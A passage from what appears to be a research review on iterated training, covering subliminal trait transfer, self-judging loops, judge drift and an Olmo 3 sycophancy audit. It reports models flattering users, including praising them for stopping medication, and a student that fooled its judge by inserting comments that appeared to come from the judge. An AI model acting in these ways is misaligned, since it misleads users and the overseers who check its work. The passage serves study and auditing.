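Training each model from the previous one does not by itself make the trait grow if the training is only imitation. Roe and colleagues saw no amplification when they continued document training without restarts. *Break Step* (2026) reports a similar result for StableLM-2 1.6B under ordinary fine-tuning on its own text. After three generations, a continued chain's writing was as varied and as predictable as a restarted chain's.

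*Break Step* also found that reusing the same random seed to sample text in every generation added a fast drift in the models' phrasing, unrelated to their traits or values. With a new seed each time, five of eight models drifted only slowly, but the other three still lost coherence within three generations. An auditor who finds two generations drifting apart would therefore want to check the sampling seeds before blaming the training data.

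In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning on a small model, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. They studied overoptimization, where a student earns high scores from its judge without giving better answers. Restarting the student each round was robust but limited how far training could improve it. Students that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The largest improvement came from training each new judge on the preference data from all rounds so far, not just the latest. A developer can therefore restart the student and still use the old ratings.

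### What growth cost in coherence

In the SFT and document runs, growing traits usually ruined the writing. One model reached nearly the maximum score for luck, but its answers were mostly repeated emojis. Models with growing hopelessness got stuck repeating apologies. A developer would quickly notice failures like these.

Sycophancy was harder to spot because some of the SFT models that became more sycophantic still wrote fluently as they praised users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery.

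Continued DPO also did less visible damage. Coherence scores generally stayed high while the trait grew, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying of their settings, because a model can become much more biased and still appear to work. They suggest that developers who keep updating a model on users' feedback should track traits that users tend to reward, such as exaggerated positivity.

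### What drift reveals about a lineage

An auditor cannot tell a trait's age from its strength. A model that mentions owls in 20% of its answers could be ten generations from a teacher with a very strong preference for owls or one generation from a teacher with a slight one. Knowing the training method narrows the possibilities. When each model is restarted and trained to imitate its predecessor, traits rarely grow, so a strong trait was probably at least as strong in earlier generations, unless it came from the initial model or outside data. When preference training continues from one generation to the next, a strong trait may have started out too weak for anyone to notice.

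The internal measure gives more detail, but it requires the original teachers as well as the initial model. Outsiders rarely have the weights of a developer's earlier models, or even a list of those models. For human ratings, the equivalent of the owl teacher would be the first judge trained on those ratings, so a developer who deletes that judge makes this kind of test impossible. Vo and colleagues also tried a direction that needs no teacher, based on how the initial model responds to questions about owls. Building it requires knowing that the trait concerns owls, and by generation ten its readings were not clearly different from zero in two of the three chains.

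An auditor who has only the student and the initial model can still compare them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that averages the difference in the two models' activations over the first few tokens of random web text, then translates that average into words. The researchers applied it to a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The top word was "cat", and an AI agent that saw the results correctly described what the model had learned. However, that model was only one generation from its teacher, and in other test models, mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace.

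*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) instead compared the two models' output scores for each possible next token. This method found more relevant words than the activation method did, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the subject. On models with many planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases, so it would give an auditor useful leads but not a complete list.

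### Traits that a scan can and cannot find

How a model stores a trait also affects whether any scan can find it. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained teachers to favor a single word, such as "seven", and students to match the teachers' next-word probabilities. Although Madl left the favored word out of the training objective, the word's probability on neutral prompts rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia 410M, because the student also learned the teacher's raised probabilities for related words such as "eight" and "nine". This kind of trait even passed to students with a separately trained base model, unlike the preferences that passed through scores on number lists.

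Such a trait is easy to detect in a finished student. Madl compared the probability the student gave each token with the probability given by students trained without the trait, and looked for the largest increase. In two model families, this scan ranked a student with the trait above one without it 99.9% and 99.6% of the time. The favored word was among the scan's top five tokens in all 32 students tested. The scan requires a set of trait-free students for comparison, but not the teacher.

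Sycophancy did not depend on any one word. Madl trained students on the outputs of a teacher that agreed with users' false claims, but left words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" out of the objective. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. The scan flagged the students as unusual, but suppressing the words it flagged did not change their behavior. Swapping parts between models showed that the sycophancy came from the inner layers, not the final layer that turns activations into words.

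Madl also tried to predict transfer before training by checking whether a student's first update pointed in the same direction the teacher had moved. This worked almost perfectly in tiny networks that recognize handwritten digits. It did no better than chance for favored words in a Qwen model, and gave only a weak signal for sycophancy. The method also requires access to the teacher.

These results come from models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the sycophancy tests used only about 20 facts. But sycophancy is more like the traits that matter in a chain of judges than a favorite word is. None of Madl's general scans could identify it, and Madl could measure it only with a test designed for it, which checked whether a student's agreement had risen more for false claims than for true ones.

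## Models that judge their own successors

The models in the owl experiment passed on text they had written, but a developer can use a model's verdicts as training data instead. In the simplest arrangement, one model writes answers, scores them, trains on the results and then judges the next round. Since 2024, researchers have measured how both the answers and the judging change when this loop receives no new human ratings.

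### One model as writer and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Meta's pretrained Llama 2 70B and Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations with human rankings of the answers. They used 3,200 top-ranked answers to teach the model to respond to users, and 1,630 example judgments to teach it to judge answers. A version of the model wrote these judgments, scoring each answer out of 5 and explaining the score, and the researchers kept judgments that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

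In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the best answer with the worst, dropped ties and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The first self-judged round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

| Measure | Seed data only | After one self-judged round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
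| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and AI judges often favor long answers, so some of the gain may come from length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and saw the same trend.

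Most of the improvement in judging came from the human rankings. Before training on the 1,630 examples, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. The examples added 13.6 points, and the two self-judged rounds added 3 more. The test set probably contained about 500 pairs, which gives a standard error of nearly 2 points, so those last 3 points could be partly due to chance.

The wording of the scoring instructions mattered more than either. With a different five-point scale, the model that had not yet been trained on the judging examples agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs, presumably because it gave many answers the same score. The human sources therefore include whoever wrote the instructions. They also include the raters whose judgments helped train Llama 2 Chat, a separate Meta model that wrote the new prompts.

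Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually. They tested only one model and did not evaluate its safety.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

DPO on answers trains judging only indirectly. *Self-Rewarding*'s successor, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), added a step in which the model compares its own judgments. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers had the model write seven answers to each prompt and judge each answer 11 times. The model then acted as a "meta-judge". For the answer whose scores varied most, it compared the judgments in pairs and picked the one it considered more accurate. DPO then trained the model on preferred judgments as well as preferred answers. To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred answer.

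| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-judging | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 63.0% |

The win rate rose every round, but the model's agreement with human rankings ended where it had started. A developer who watched only the win rate, which again came from GPT-4, would have missed this. But the human rankings covered answers written by people, while the model was trained on its own answers. The researchers suspected that this mismatch caused the later decline in agreement, so agreement may have declined less on the answers the model actually scored.

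The meta-judge became biased after one round of training. It picked the judgment that gave the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63%. When two judgments gave the same score, it picked the first one shown 87.8% of the time, up from 47.8%. The judge learned from these choices to score generously. Its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judging skill in the first two rounds only.

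### How errors build up when the judge keeps changing

Smaller models can get worse at answering too. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran two rounds of self-judged training on versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers, and compared self-judging with an outside reward model that also had access to correct answers during training.

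| Judge | Llama 2: start, round 1, round 2 | Llama 3: start, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 49.4%, 48.0%, 40.1% | 80.2%, 81.0%, 80.7% |
| The model itself, with CREAM | 49.4%, 48.8%, 50.5% | 80.2%, 81.7%, 83.4% |
| Outside reward model plus correct answers | 49.4%, 58.9%, 59.4% | 80.2%, 83.1%, 82.1% |

Wang and colleagues blame forced choices. When two answers are about equally good, the judge still has to pick one, and DPO then trains the model as if the difference were real. The next judge carries that error forward and introduces more. In Llama 3, the judges before and after the first self-judged round ranked only 39% of answer pairs the same way. After the second round the figure was 46%, still below the 50% expected by chance.

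CREAM treats disagreement between the current judge and its predecessor as a sign that the preference labels may be unreliable. If the two judges agree on 73% of pairs, training treats each preferred answer as having won with probability 0.73 instead of 1. This soft label reflects how stable the judgments are from one judge to the next, not how much people disagree. The comparison would not reveal a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

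*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separated the harm done by bad labels from the harm done by a changing judge. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions for three rounds and used GPT-5 as the standard for both answers and verdicts. At the start, the model's verdicts matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and self-judging raised the share of good answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then flipped some correct verdicts. When this lowered starting agreement to 80.6%, the share of good answers rose by only 0.3 points, and at 72.1% agreement it fell by 13.3 points.

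In the 72.1% case, a second copy received the same first update but kept the original judge afterward. Over the next two rounds, the self-judging copy lost another 12.8 points, while the copy with the fixed judge lost 0.1. Almost all the later loss therefore came from letting the judge change.

The problem can appear without deliberate errors. Three of the four models that Zhu and colleagues tested improved under ordinary self-judging, but the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 88.6% good answers to 45.4%. At the start, its verdicts had matched GPT-5's only 71.8% of the time. When the researchers weakened the parts of each update that would have changed its verdicts on 16 test answers, it finished with 84.4% good answers.

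Passing a test at every round does not rule out such a decline. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on a limited test but lowers true performance. Their example proves that this can happen but does not show that it is common.

In one setting, though, a changing judge did better than a fixed one. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B grade its own medical answers against criteria that physicians had written for each conversation, about 11 on average. GPT-4.1 then scored the model on a harder set of questions. The score rose from 0.147 to 0.500 with self-grading, and to 0.446 when a fixed copy of the original model did the grading. The model's agreement with physicians' grading did not fall during training.

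The judge's task probably explains the difference. Qwen checked whether an answer met a specific human-written criterion, which leaves less room for its own preferences than deciding which answer is better. Each question also brought in new judgment from physicians, although no physician rated the model's new answers. The gains were smaller when Ye and colleagues used synthetic data instead.

### A fixed judge and a stronger student

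Keeping the old judge prevents it from drifting, but the student may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Their judge, which represented an earlier generation, stayed fixed and could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The student started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of such a judge, because a judge that accepts everything looks accurate when most answers are correct. The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

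MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP incorrect ones, and it rejects TN incorrect answers and FN correct ones. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

Suppose 70 of a student's 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The student's average reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. Later in training, only 65 answers are correct, but the judge accepts 64 of them and 28 of the 35 wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.92 while the MCC falls to 0.32. These numbers are invented, but the baseline without a critic followed the same pattern.

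The student had learned to persuade the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge itself. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the student's model also played the critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Debate kept the judge reliable for longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to a student trained on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The baseline lost much of its improvement when training continued too long.

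In early debate trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. They also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for winning. A weaker judge's reliability declined faster, but letting the student reply to the critic made up for some of the loss.

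Kenton and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to subjective questions, where the judge has no settled answer to check arguments against. A saved record of the original raters' choices would help only partly, because it covers only old answers, not those the student has since learned to write.

### The Alignment Game

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically where selection leads if it never stops, in a loop with two selectors: the owner (the company that builds the model) and the public (everyone who uses it). None of the self-judging experiments above shows this.

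In each round, the owner draws a batch of outputs and selects among them, and the next model learns to reproduce the selection. The public then uses that model and keeps some of its outputs by sharing or upvoting them. Those outputs join the data for the next round. Both sides choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, with a fixed score r for every possible output. In a batch of K, selection multiplies an output's share of the data by

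H(x) = average of K·exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + Σ exp(r(y))]

where the sum covers the other K − 1 outputs and the average covers all the batches that could have been drawn. Outputs with H above 1 become more common and those with H below 1 become rarer.

The long-run result depends on how far a company's favorite outputs overlap with its users' favorites. If they are identical, all other outputs disappear exponentially. Several equally good favorites can survive in the proportions the first model gave them, but a single favorite eventually becomes the only output. Falahati and colleagues conclude that agreement between a company and its users speeds up the loss of variety.

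If the public's favorites and the owner's overlap only partly, only the shared ones survive. An output disappears if one of them loves it and the other merely likes it.

If the owner and the public have no favorites in common, only the owner's remain. Of those, the model converges to the ones the public dislikes least.

Falahati and colleagues then prove that, whenever the two sides' favorites differ, no such process can have all of these properties:

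- Outputs that only one side ranks highest keep a lasting share.
- Swapping the owner's and the public's preferences leaves the result unchanged.
- The result does not depend on what the first model tended to write.

The paper presents this as a choice about which property to give up. Its other results suggest a narrower choice, because the first property fails with partial overlap and with none. A designer who accepted unequal influence would still lose the outputs that only one side ranks highest, and would need a different selection process to keep them.

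### A minority answer over ten rounds

To see how the loss happens, suppose the model writes only two answers, A and B, equally often at first. The owner and the public both choose from pairs of answers, and when a pair contains both A and B, they choose A 60% of the time. The next model is trained only on the public's choices and reproduces them exactly.

If B's current share is b, one selection changes it to

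b − 0.2 × b × (1 − b)

The first selection gives 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. Two selections make up a round.

| Round | B's share after the owner chooses | B's share after the public chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.3% |

People's preferences stay the same. In round ten, they would still choose B 40% of the time if shown one answer of each kind, but they rarely see such a pair. Once B makes up 10% of the model's answers, 81% of pairs contain two A answers, so people who prefer B can't choose it. From then on, each round removes about a third of B's remaining share.

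### Testing the assumptions

The theorems assume that preferences never change. Real users may come to like what they see most often, which would speed up B's decline. They may also tire of A and favor B because it is rare, which could stabilize the mix. Falahati and colleagues leave this interaction to future work.

Perfect fitting is also unrealistic, and imperfect training can make B rarer or more common than the formula gives. In round ten of the example, a training set of 100 answers would contain no B about 26% of the time, so B could vanish by chance long before the formula reaches zero. But a developer who restarts each round from the same base model may reintroduce B, because the base model still writes it.

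The theorem for disjoint favorites assumes a version of perfect fitting in which each new model exactly matches the owner's selection. The outcome can change if the public's selection becomes the training data, as in the example. Suppose the owner chooses A from 60% of mixed pairs and the public then chooses B from 60%. If B starts with a 70% share, the owner cuts it to 65.8% and the public raises it to 70.3%. B keeps gaining and eventually wins. If B starts at 50%, it ends the first round at 49.95% and slowly loses. The owner's power therefore depends on how much of the public's selection reaches the next model and on the shares of A and B in the first model's output.

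The paper's experiments support the theory only in two simple settings. In one, the outputs were points on a plane, and each side preferred the points inside a circle. In the other, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote sentences, and each side preferred a certain length. When these preferences conflicted, the sentences settled at around four words, while the public wanted five or six. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in its description of the setup but three to four in its results. Four words fits the theorem only if the second range is right.

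The last assumption is that curated synthetic data eventually overwhelms the original data, which developers can prevent. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) found that including real data in each round of retraining limits drift, and it cites earlier work in which a small amount was enough. It also cites evidence that adding synthetic data to the original data is safer than replacing the original data.

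But a stable mix may still be far from what people want. Suppose 10% of the training data in each round of the example is new human-written answers, 40% of which are B. B then settles at about 10% of the model's answers instead of disappearing. Even if half the data is human-written, B reaches only 32%, because the owner and the public keep selecting against it in the other half.

### What fresh human ratings would change

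New ratings differ from new human-written data, and they don't automatically protect a minority view. In the example, the public's new choices in every round help eliminate B. Whether new ratings preserve a view depends on how raters see the options and how the developer combines their votes.

Suppose instead that each of 100 raters sees a large batch containing both answers, and that 60 always pick A and 40 always pick B. If the developer trains the next model on all 100 picks, B's share is 40% in every round. If the developer first merges the votes into one score, A's 0.405 lead in score multiplies its odds by about 1.5 at each selection from a large batch, and B disappears again.

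In their separate work on curated synthetic data, Falahati and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Selecting with several different reward functions prevents collapse and leads to a stable mix of outputs. The mix is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, which means it maximizes a weighted product of the benefits to each group. That product drops sharply if any group gets almost nothing. To use this approach, a developer needs to know which raters share which preferences.

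Fresh ratings would also keep copying errors from building up. In the earlier calculation of agreement between judges, the eleventh judge matched human labels 53.2% of the time. A judge trained directly on new ratings would match them 80% of the time, as the first judge did, if its errors were like the first judge's.

None of the experiments above collected new human ratings in every round, so the evidence for this benefit is indirect. *CREAM* comes closest by testing an outside judge. After two rounds, Llama 2 scored 59.4% with that judge and 40.1% when it judged itself, but the outside judge could consult correct answers, which human raters often lack. When Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to correct some of the model's wrong verdicts, the share of good answers reached 95.6%, compared with 92.2% without corrections. Both results suggest that outside judgments help when they are more reliable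 than the model's own, but they don't establish how many human ratings a developer would need or how well those ratings would work for questions of value.

Checking a judge takes far fewer ratings than retraining it. If a judge is known to match people on 80% of pairs, about 530 newly rated pairs are enough to detect a drop to 75% roughly four times out of five. The pairs should contain the student's current answers, because the judge scores those answers in training.

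If a developer hires different raters for the fifth round, though, the judge may move toward the new raters' preferences, and an auditor could mistake that shift for drift in the model. To measure how far the two groups differ, the developer could have the new raters judge some of the original pairs. If it kept a record of who the original raters were, it could also have some of them judge new answers to check whether the latest model still reflects their preferences.

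## Olmo 3: tracing sycophancy through an openly documented pipeline

Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's training to see which teacher or judge caused a behavior, but they can with Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described how they made the models, and they released the training data, the code and copies of the models from each stage. In 2026, other researchers used these releases to investigate why the 7-billion-parameter chat model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, so often abandoned correct answers when users objected.

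### Three sources of preference pairs

Olmo 3 7B Instruct went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The DPO stage used 259,922 pairs of answers from three sources:

| Source | Pairs | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed teachers | About 125,000 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| AI judge | About 125,000 | GPT-4.1's highest-scored of four | GPT-4.1's lowest-scored of four |
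| Multi-turn conversations | 10,000 | GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B | GPT-3.5 or Qwen3-0.6B |

For the pairs from two fixed teachers, Ettinger and colleagues labeled the larger model's answer as preferred, without having a person or a model compare the answers. Researchers call this shortcut delta learning because the student learns from the difference (the "delta") between the two answers.

For the judged pairs, they drew four models per prompt from a list of 22 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers using UltraFeedback's instructions. GPT-4.1 was also on the list, so it sometimes scored its own answers. Two of the four models always came from a group of seven weaker ones. An earlier version without this rule did not improve on the institute's older data, probably because the preferred and rejected answers were too similar.

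Both kinds of data improved the model's average benchmark score. A development version averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks before DPO. After DPO, it averaged 57.6 with the delta-learning pairs alone, 57.4 with the judged pairs alone and 60.4 with both.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, answers by Llama 3.2 3B initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the average.

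DPO pushes the student along the difference between the two answers, so the student can go well past both. This is useful when the answers differ in quality. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting model matched Tülu 3, an earlier open model whose preference data required GPT-4o judgments costing about $10,000. But the two teachers also differ in ways nobody meant to teach, and DPO may exaggerate those differences too.

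### Where the public record ends

Anyone can download Olmo 3's pretraining text, its SFT examples and its preference pairs. These records show some of the people involved, at least as groups. For example, 30,248 of the DPO prompts came from WildChat users. The institute's researchers also influenced the model by choosing between finished versions, partly based on informal trials they call "vibe tests".

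The preferences themselves trace back to other companies' models. About half of the preferred answers were written by Qwen3-32B, for which Alibaba released the weights but not the training data. The verdicts of GPT-4.1 trace back to OpenAI, which has released neither the weights nor the training data for that model. GPT-4.1 also wrote many of the SFT answers, and Qwen3-32B also scored chat answers during reinforcement learning. The chat model started from a reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 and from QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model.

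Anyone who rated answers for these companies could therefore have influenced Olmo by several routes. Olmo's records list the models along those routes but not the raters.

### Measuring when the model gives in

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one narrow form of sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. A user asks a factual multiple-choice question, the model answers correctly, and the user objects. The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of these conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer.

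The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly. They averaged the results over 11 objections tried on each question, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Olmo gave in 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after reinforcement learning, so nearly all the increase came during DPO.

The average combines objections with very different effects. One never changed an answer at any stage, while another changed 65% of answers before DPO and 92% after. Six other objections named a specific wrong option, and Olmo gave in to those 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after. DPO therefore made Olmo more likely to give in when the user objected without offering an alternative, but it did not create the model's tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer.

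### From the DPO stage to a pair of teachers

To find out which data was responsible, Blank and colleagues returned to the SFT model and ran DPO on each main source separately. The judged pairs raised the rate to 21%. The delta-learning pairs raised it to 38% according to the paper's results table, or 35% according to its text. Both figures are higher than the rate with all the data combined.

On the same test, the two teachers behind those pairs give in 13.6% of the time (Qwen3-32B) and 0.6% of the time (Qwen3-0.6B). To test whether this difference had caused the increase, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on the same prompts, with answers from other pairs of teachers. They used nine teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families and always paired models from the same family.

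They predicted each student's rate from

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C is the sycophantic agreement rate of the teacher that wrote the preferred answers, and s_R is the rate of the teacher that wrote the rejected ones. For Olmo's original teachers, the ratio is about 22.5 and its logarithm is 3.1.

The formula comes from how DPO scores answers. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the score that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the first model's probability of writing a given answer and the second's. Blank and colleagues replaced these probabilities with the two teacher models' sycophancy rates. This bold simplification assumes that what the student learns from ordinary answers carries over to conversations in which a user objects.

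Overall, the prediction accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). On a line fitted to the published rates, doubling the ratio between the teachers adds about 4 percentage points to the student's rate.

However, much of this fit depends on one teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, whose very low rate produces the most extreme ratios. Without the six pairs that include it, the same calculation gives an R² of only about 0.18. The formula is good at predicting what happens when two teachers differ enormously, but it is of little use for teachers that are fairly similar.

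### Reversing the labels

Six combinations of teachers appear in both orders, so each can be compared with its own reversal. The SFT model's starting rate was 12.5%.

| Teachers, more sycophantic first | Teachers' rates | Student's rate, first teacher preferred | Student's rate, second teacher preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 6.7%, 0.6% | 28.0% | 0.5% |
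| Qwen3 14B and 0.6B | 5.3%, 0.6% | 36.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 8B and 1B | 44.9%, 24.2% | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B and 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B and 14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 6.6% | 24.5% |

The top row is the best evidence that the choice of teachers caused Olmo's sycophancy. Reversing the labels lowered the student's rate from 38.1% to 0.6%, far below where it started. As with the bold headings, the student trained on the original labels went well beyond both of its teachers.

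In most of these combinations, the more sycophantic teacher is also the larger and more capable one, so size could be the cause. The last two rows separate the two explanations because the smaller model is more sycophantic in both. The OLMo 2 result supports sycophancy as the cause, since preferring the smaller model produced the more sycophantic student. The Qwen3 result is evidence against this, since preferring the larger model raised the student's rate to 24.5%, even though that model gives in slightly less often than the smaller one. Some other property of larger models probably matters as well. Each order of teachers has only one student, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

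Reversing the labels is not a practical fix for sycophancy. The student trained to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's answers got 39.3% of a broad set of test questions right, compared with 57.7% for the student trained on the original labels. Part of that drop came from answers that hit the length limit before giving a choice. Qwen3-0.6B itself also gives in 59% of the time when an objection names a specific wrong answer.

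### Other methods and other models

Methods other than DPO also have this effect. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model with six others that learn from preferred and rejected answers, including SimPO, and all six produced rates of 32% or more. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced 21%. Most of the increase therefore depends on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, which an auditor who examined only the preferred ones would miss.

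The researchers also repeated the test on Tülu 3 8B. Its original preference data came from a pool of models with GPT-4o as the judge, and the model's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When they kept Tülu's prompts but took the answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. The effect therefore does not depend on Olmo's prompts or its base model.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain why a fixed pair of teachers is especially likely to cause such side effects. Suppose a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points, appears in a share p_C of one teacher's answers and p_R of the other's. Someone who saw only that feature, and guessed at random when it was in both answers or neither, would identify the preferred answer with accuracy

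½ + ½ |p_C − p_R|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points predict which answer is labeled as preferred with 70% accuracy. Collecting more pairs does not reduce this accuracy, because the same two models write all of them. With a varied pool of teachers, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the preferred answer and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points predict the label less well.

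Curci and colleagues studied style and benchmark scores, not sycophancy, but the same reasoning may explain why Olmo's judged pairs had a smaller effect. But a pool of models doesn't remove a bias that most strong models share. Blank and colleagues suggest that more capable models tend to be more sycophantic and to win GPT-4.1's comparisons, which would explain why the judged pairs still raised the rate to 21%. They recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select from a large pool.

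The two groups disagree about how well delta learning works in general. Curci and colleagues found that an older OLMo model with 1 billion parameters gained 4.8 points on average from data with many teachers and nothing from data with two teachers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that the two kinds of data worked about equally well.

### Why reading the data would not have found the cause

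Only about 4% of Olmo's preference pairs contain more than one exchange, so few could show a model giving in to a user, which is the obvious thing to look for. Blank and colleagues searched those 10,000 conversations for phrases that suggest a correction and found 257 candidates. An AI rater found that 11 of these, or 0.004% of the dataset, concerned facts.

None of them shows the behavior. In most, the user asks the model to add or update something it missed. Both answers comply, and the preferred one is the better answer.

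A subtler possibility is that the preferred answers agree with users more in general, and that the student learned to agree from them. The researchers checked this by having Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly both answers in every pair endorsed the user's views. It rated 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was the preferred one 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the belief was true.

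A careful reader would therefore have expected this data to make Olmo less sycophantic. As with the selected Tulu pairs described earlier, each label looks sensible on its own, but here the problem comes from a difference between two writers.

### Two failed searches for the responsible examples

Blank and colleagues next tried two automated methods of finding the pairs that mattered most.

Probe-based attribution looks for training pairs that resemble the change in the model. The researchers recorded the average activations of the SFT and DPO models as they answered the test questions, then subtracted the SFT average from the DPO average to get the direction in which DPO had moved the model. For each training pair, they also subtracted the SFT model's activations on the rejected answer from its activations on the preferred one. They suspected that pairs whose difference pointed in nearly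 the same direction as the overall change had contributed to it.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, had already used the method successfully on OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. That model had learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests that it previously refused, and removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs eliminated 63% of that behavior. But removing as many as 60,000 pairs made no real difference to Olmo 3's sycophancy.

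Logit-linear selection is the method behind the trait-carrying Tulu 2.5 pairs in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. It gives each pair a weight based on an instruction s:

w = {[log p(preferred | s) − log p(preferred)] − [log p(rejected | s) − log p(rejected)]} / combined length

Suppose each answer is 20 tokens long, and the instruction raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 0.6 and that of the rejected answer by 0.2. The weight is then (0.6 − 0.2)/40, or 0.01. Pairs with high weights should push a student to behave as if it had received the instruction.

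Telling the SFT model to yield to social pressure and change any disputed answer made it give in on 38.6% of a set of trial questions, up from 22.6%. Telling it that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user raised the rate by less than one percentage point. An auditor who used the second instruction would have been looking for pairs that push toward a different behavior than giving in.

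Even with the better instruction, the method failed on Olmo's data. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-weighted delta-learning pairs were less than 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on random ones, and with Olmo's own training settings there was no difference. Removing the highest-weighted pairs did not reduce sycophancy either. The same procedure did increase sycophancy when the researchers applied it to Tulu 2.5, so the method was sound, but in Olmo's data no small group of pairs contributed much more to sycophancy than the rest.

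The effect of dataset size supports this explanation. Training on randomly chosen delta-learning pairs gave the following rates:

| Pairs | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.5% |
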